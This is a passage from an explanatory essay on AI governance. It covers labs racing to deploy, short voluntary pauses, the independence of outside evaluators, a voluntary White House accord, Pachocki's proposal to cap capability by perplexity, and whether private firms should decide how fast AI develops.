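A and B each gain 1 by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 5. The employees describe this pressure in their letter when they write that no company wants to slow down alone. A pact would solve the problem, and so would a court that reliably imposed a penalty of 2 for rushing, because taking care would then be the better choice whatever the other lab did. Zuckerberg's answer and Amodei's could both work here, and the choice between them depends on whether courts can impose a big enough penalty.

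Labs have sometimes slowed down on their own. Zuckerberg said that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months, adding, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). These cases support the argument in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026). A lab that says it is waiting for an agreement has no good excuse for skipping delays it can already manage on its own.

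But the delays were short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the hold on the large training run ended on 28 August, ten days after the company announced it. Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two. Open models are about four months behind, so a lab that stopped alone for a year would lose its lead long before the year was over, and the most advanced models would then belong to whoever had not stopped. There is therefore good evidence that labs can pause alone for weeks or months, but little that they could sustain the longer slowdown Amodei thinks necessary.

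### Who checks the evaluators?

Amodei and Zuckerberg both support using outside evaluators, at least in principle. Zuckerberg said that Meta already used them in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too".

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank doesn't choose its supervisors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that stands to lose $200 million a year has a strong reason to avoid upsetting its client, however conscientious its staff are.

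The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach and which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But according to the magazine, some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These connections don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they are a good reason for METR and Anthropic to disclose them prominently and for another evaluator without such ties to check important findings, especially when the lab under investigation is Anthropic's main rival.

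Evaluators' limited access has been another problem. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them employees' full access, partly to protect intellectual property. In another post, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded". The labs' caution is understandable, since an evaluator who works with several competitors could carry secrets between them. But if a lab decides what its evaluators may see, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding information to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

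A public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all large labs. It could also let the evaluators publish a safety concern without the lab's consent. That would be much closer to the arrangement in banking, and no lab could then punish a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

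Meta could sign this accord without contradicting Zuckerberg, because each company polices itself and nobody has to slow down. For the same reason, the accord does little about the race in the table above. It may usefully improve how a lab checks its own work, but if a company ignores its promises, outsiders can do little except complain. The signers also did not include the open-source groups and small developers whose models might one day face the same expectations.

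### Pachocki's common limits

In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of capability until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He wanted to measure capability with perplexity, among other things. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n pieces of text that actually came next, then

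perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability were always 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models whose perplexity falls below some number.

This is attractive because developers can measure it while a model is still in training, before it has tools to do any damage. Any developer, open or closed, could do the calculation on the same text. But models divide text into pieces differently, so somebody has to adjust the scores to make them comparable. A model can also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, through later training or through the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI's own Astra did much better with different supporting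 software. Judging how dangerous a model is would therefore depend heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements".

His plan treats late entrants better than an equal speed limit would, because leaders such as OpenAI would reach a ceiling first. The difficulty is who sets the ceiling and who decides that the milestone has been met. A leading lab could argue for a ceiling just above its next model, or for a milestone that its own monitoring tools already meet. It could also use the wait to collect chips and ideas, then pull ahead again as soon as the limit ended.

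A developer that publishes its model would have trouble keeping the promise, because other people could train the model past the ceiling. A rule could make those people responsible for the extra training, as SB 1047 would have done for the most expensive retraining.

Altman hoped that the field could "agree" to common limits. Antitrust lawyers worry about this kind of agreement between competitors. Limits set by law would avoid that problem and also bind companies that refused to agree.

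### Should private firms decide at all?

Some critics think Amodei and Zuckerberg are arguing over which companies should hold a power that no company should have. Scott thinks the open-weights letter and the employees' letter lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which AI spreads throughout society while the few companies building the most advanced systems become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future and Yank-Jacobs similarly object to the power Meta would keep under Zuckerberg's plan.

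Their objection applies at least as strongly to Zuckerberg's reply as to Amodei's pact, because the public has no more say when each lab sets its own pace than when the labs set it together. Amodei has moved partway towards the critics' position. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He still expects labs to supply most of the evidence, which is unavoidable while they alone have the newest models, so the evaluators' independence matters more than almost any other detail of his plan.

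Public control might not produce the result the warning labs want. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anyone who objects to private companies deciding the pace has to take an elected president's refusal seriously, even if they think it reckless. The labs can still slow themselves and try to persuade voters. China's Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of the rule-making. The newspaper has its own interests, but most of the people a catastrophe would affect live outside the United States and have no vote on what Trump or the labs decide.
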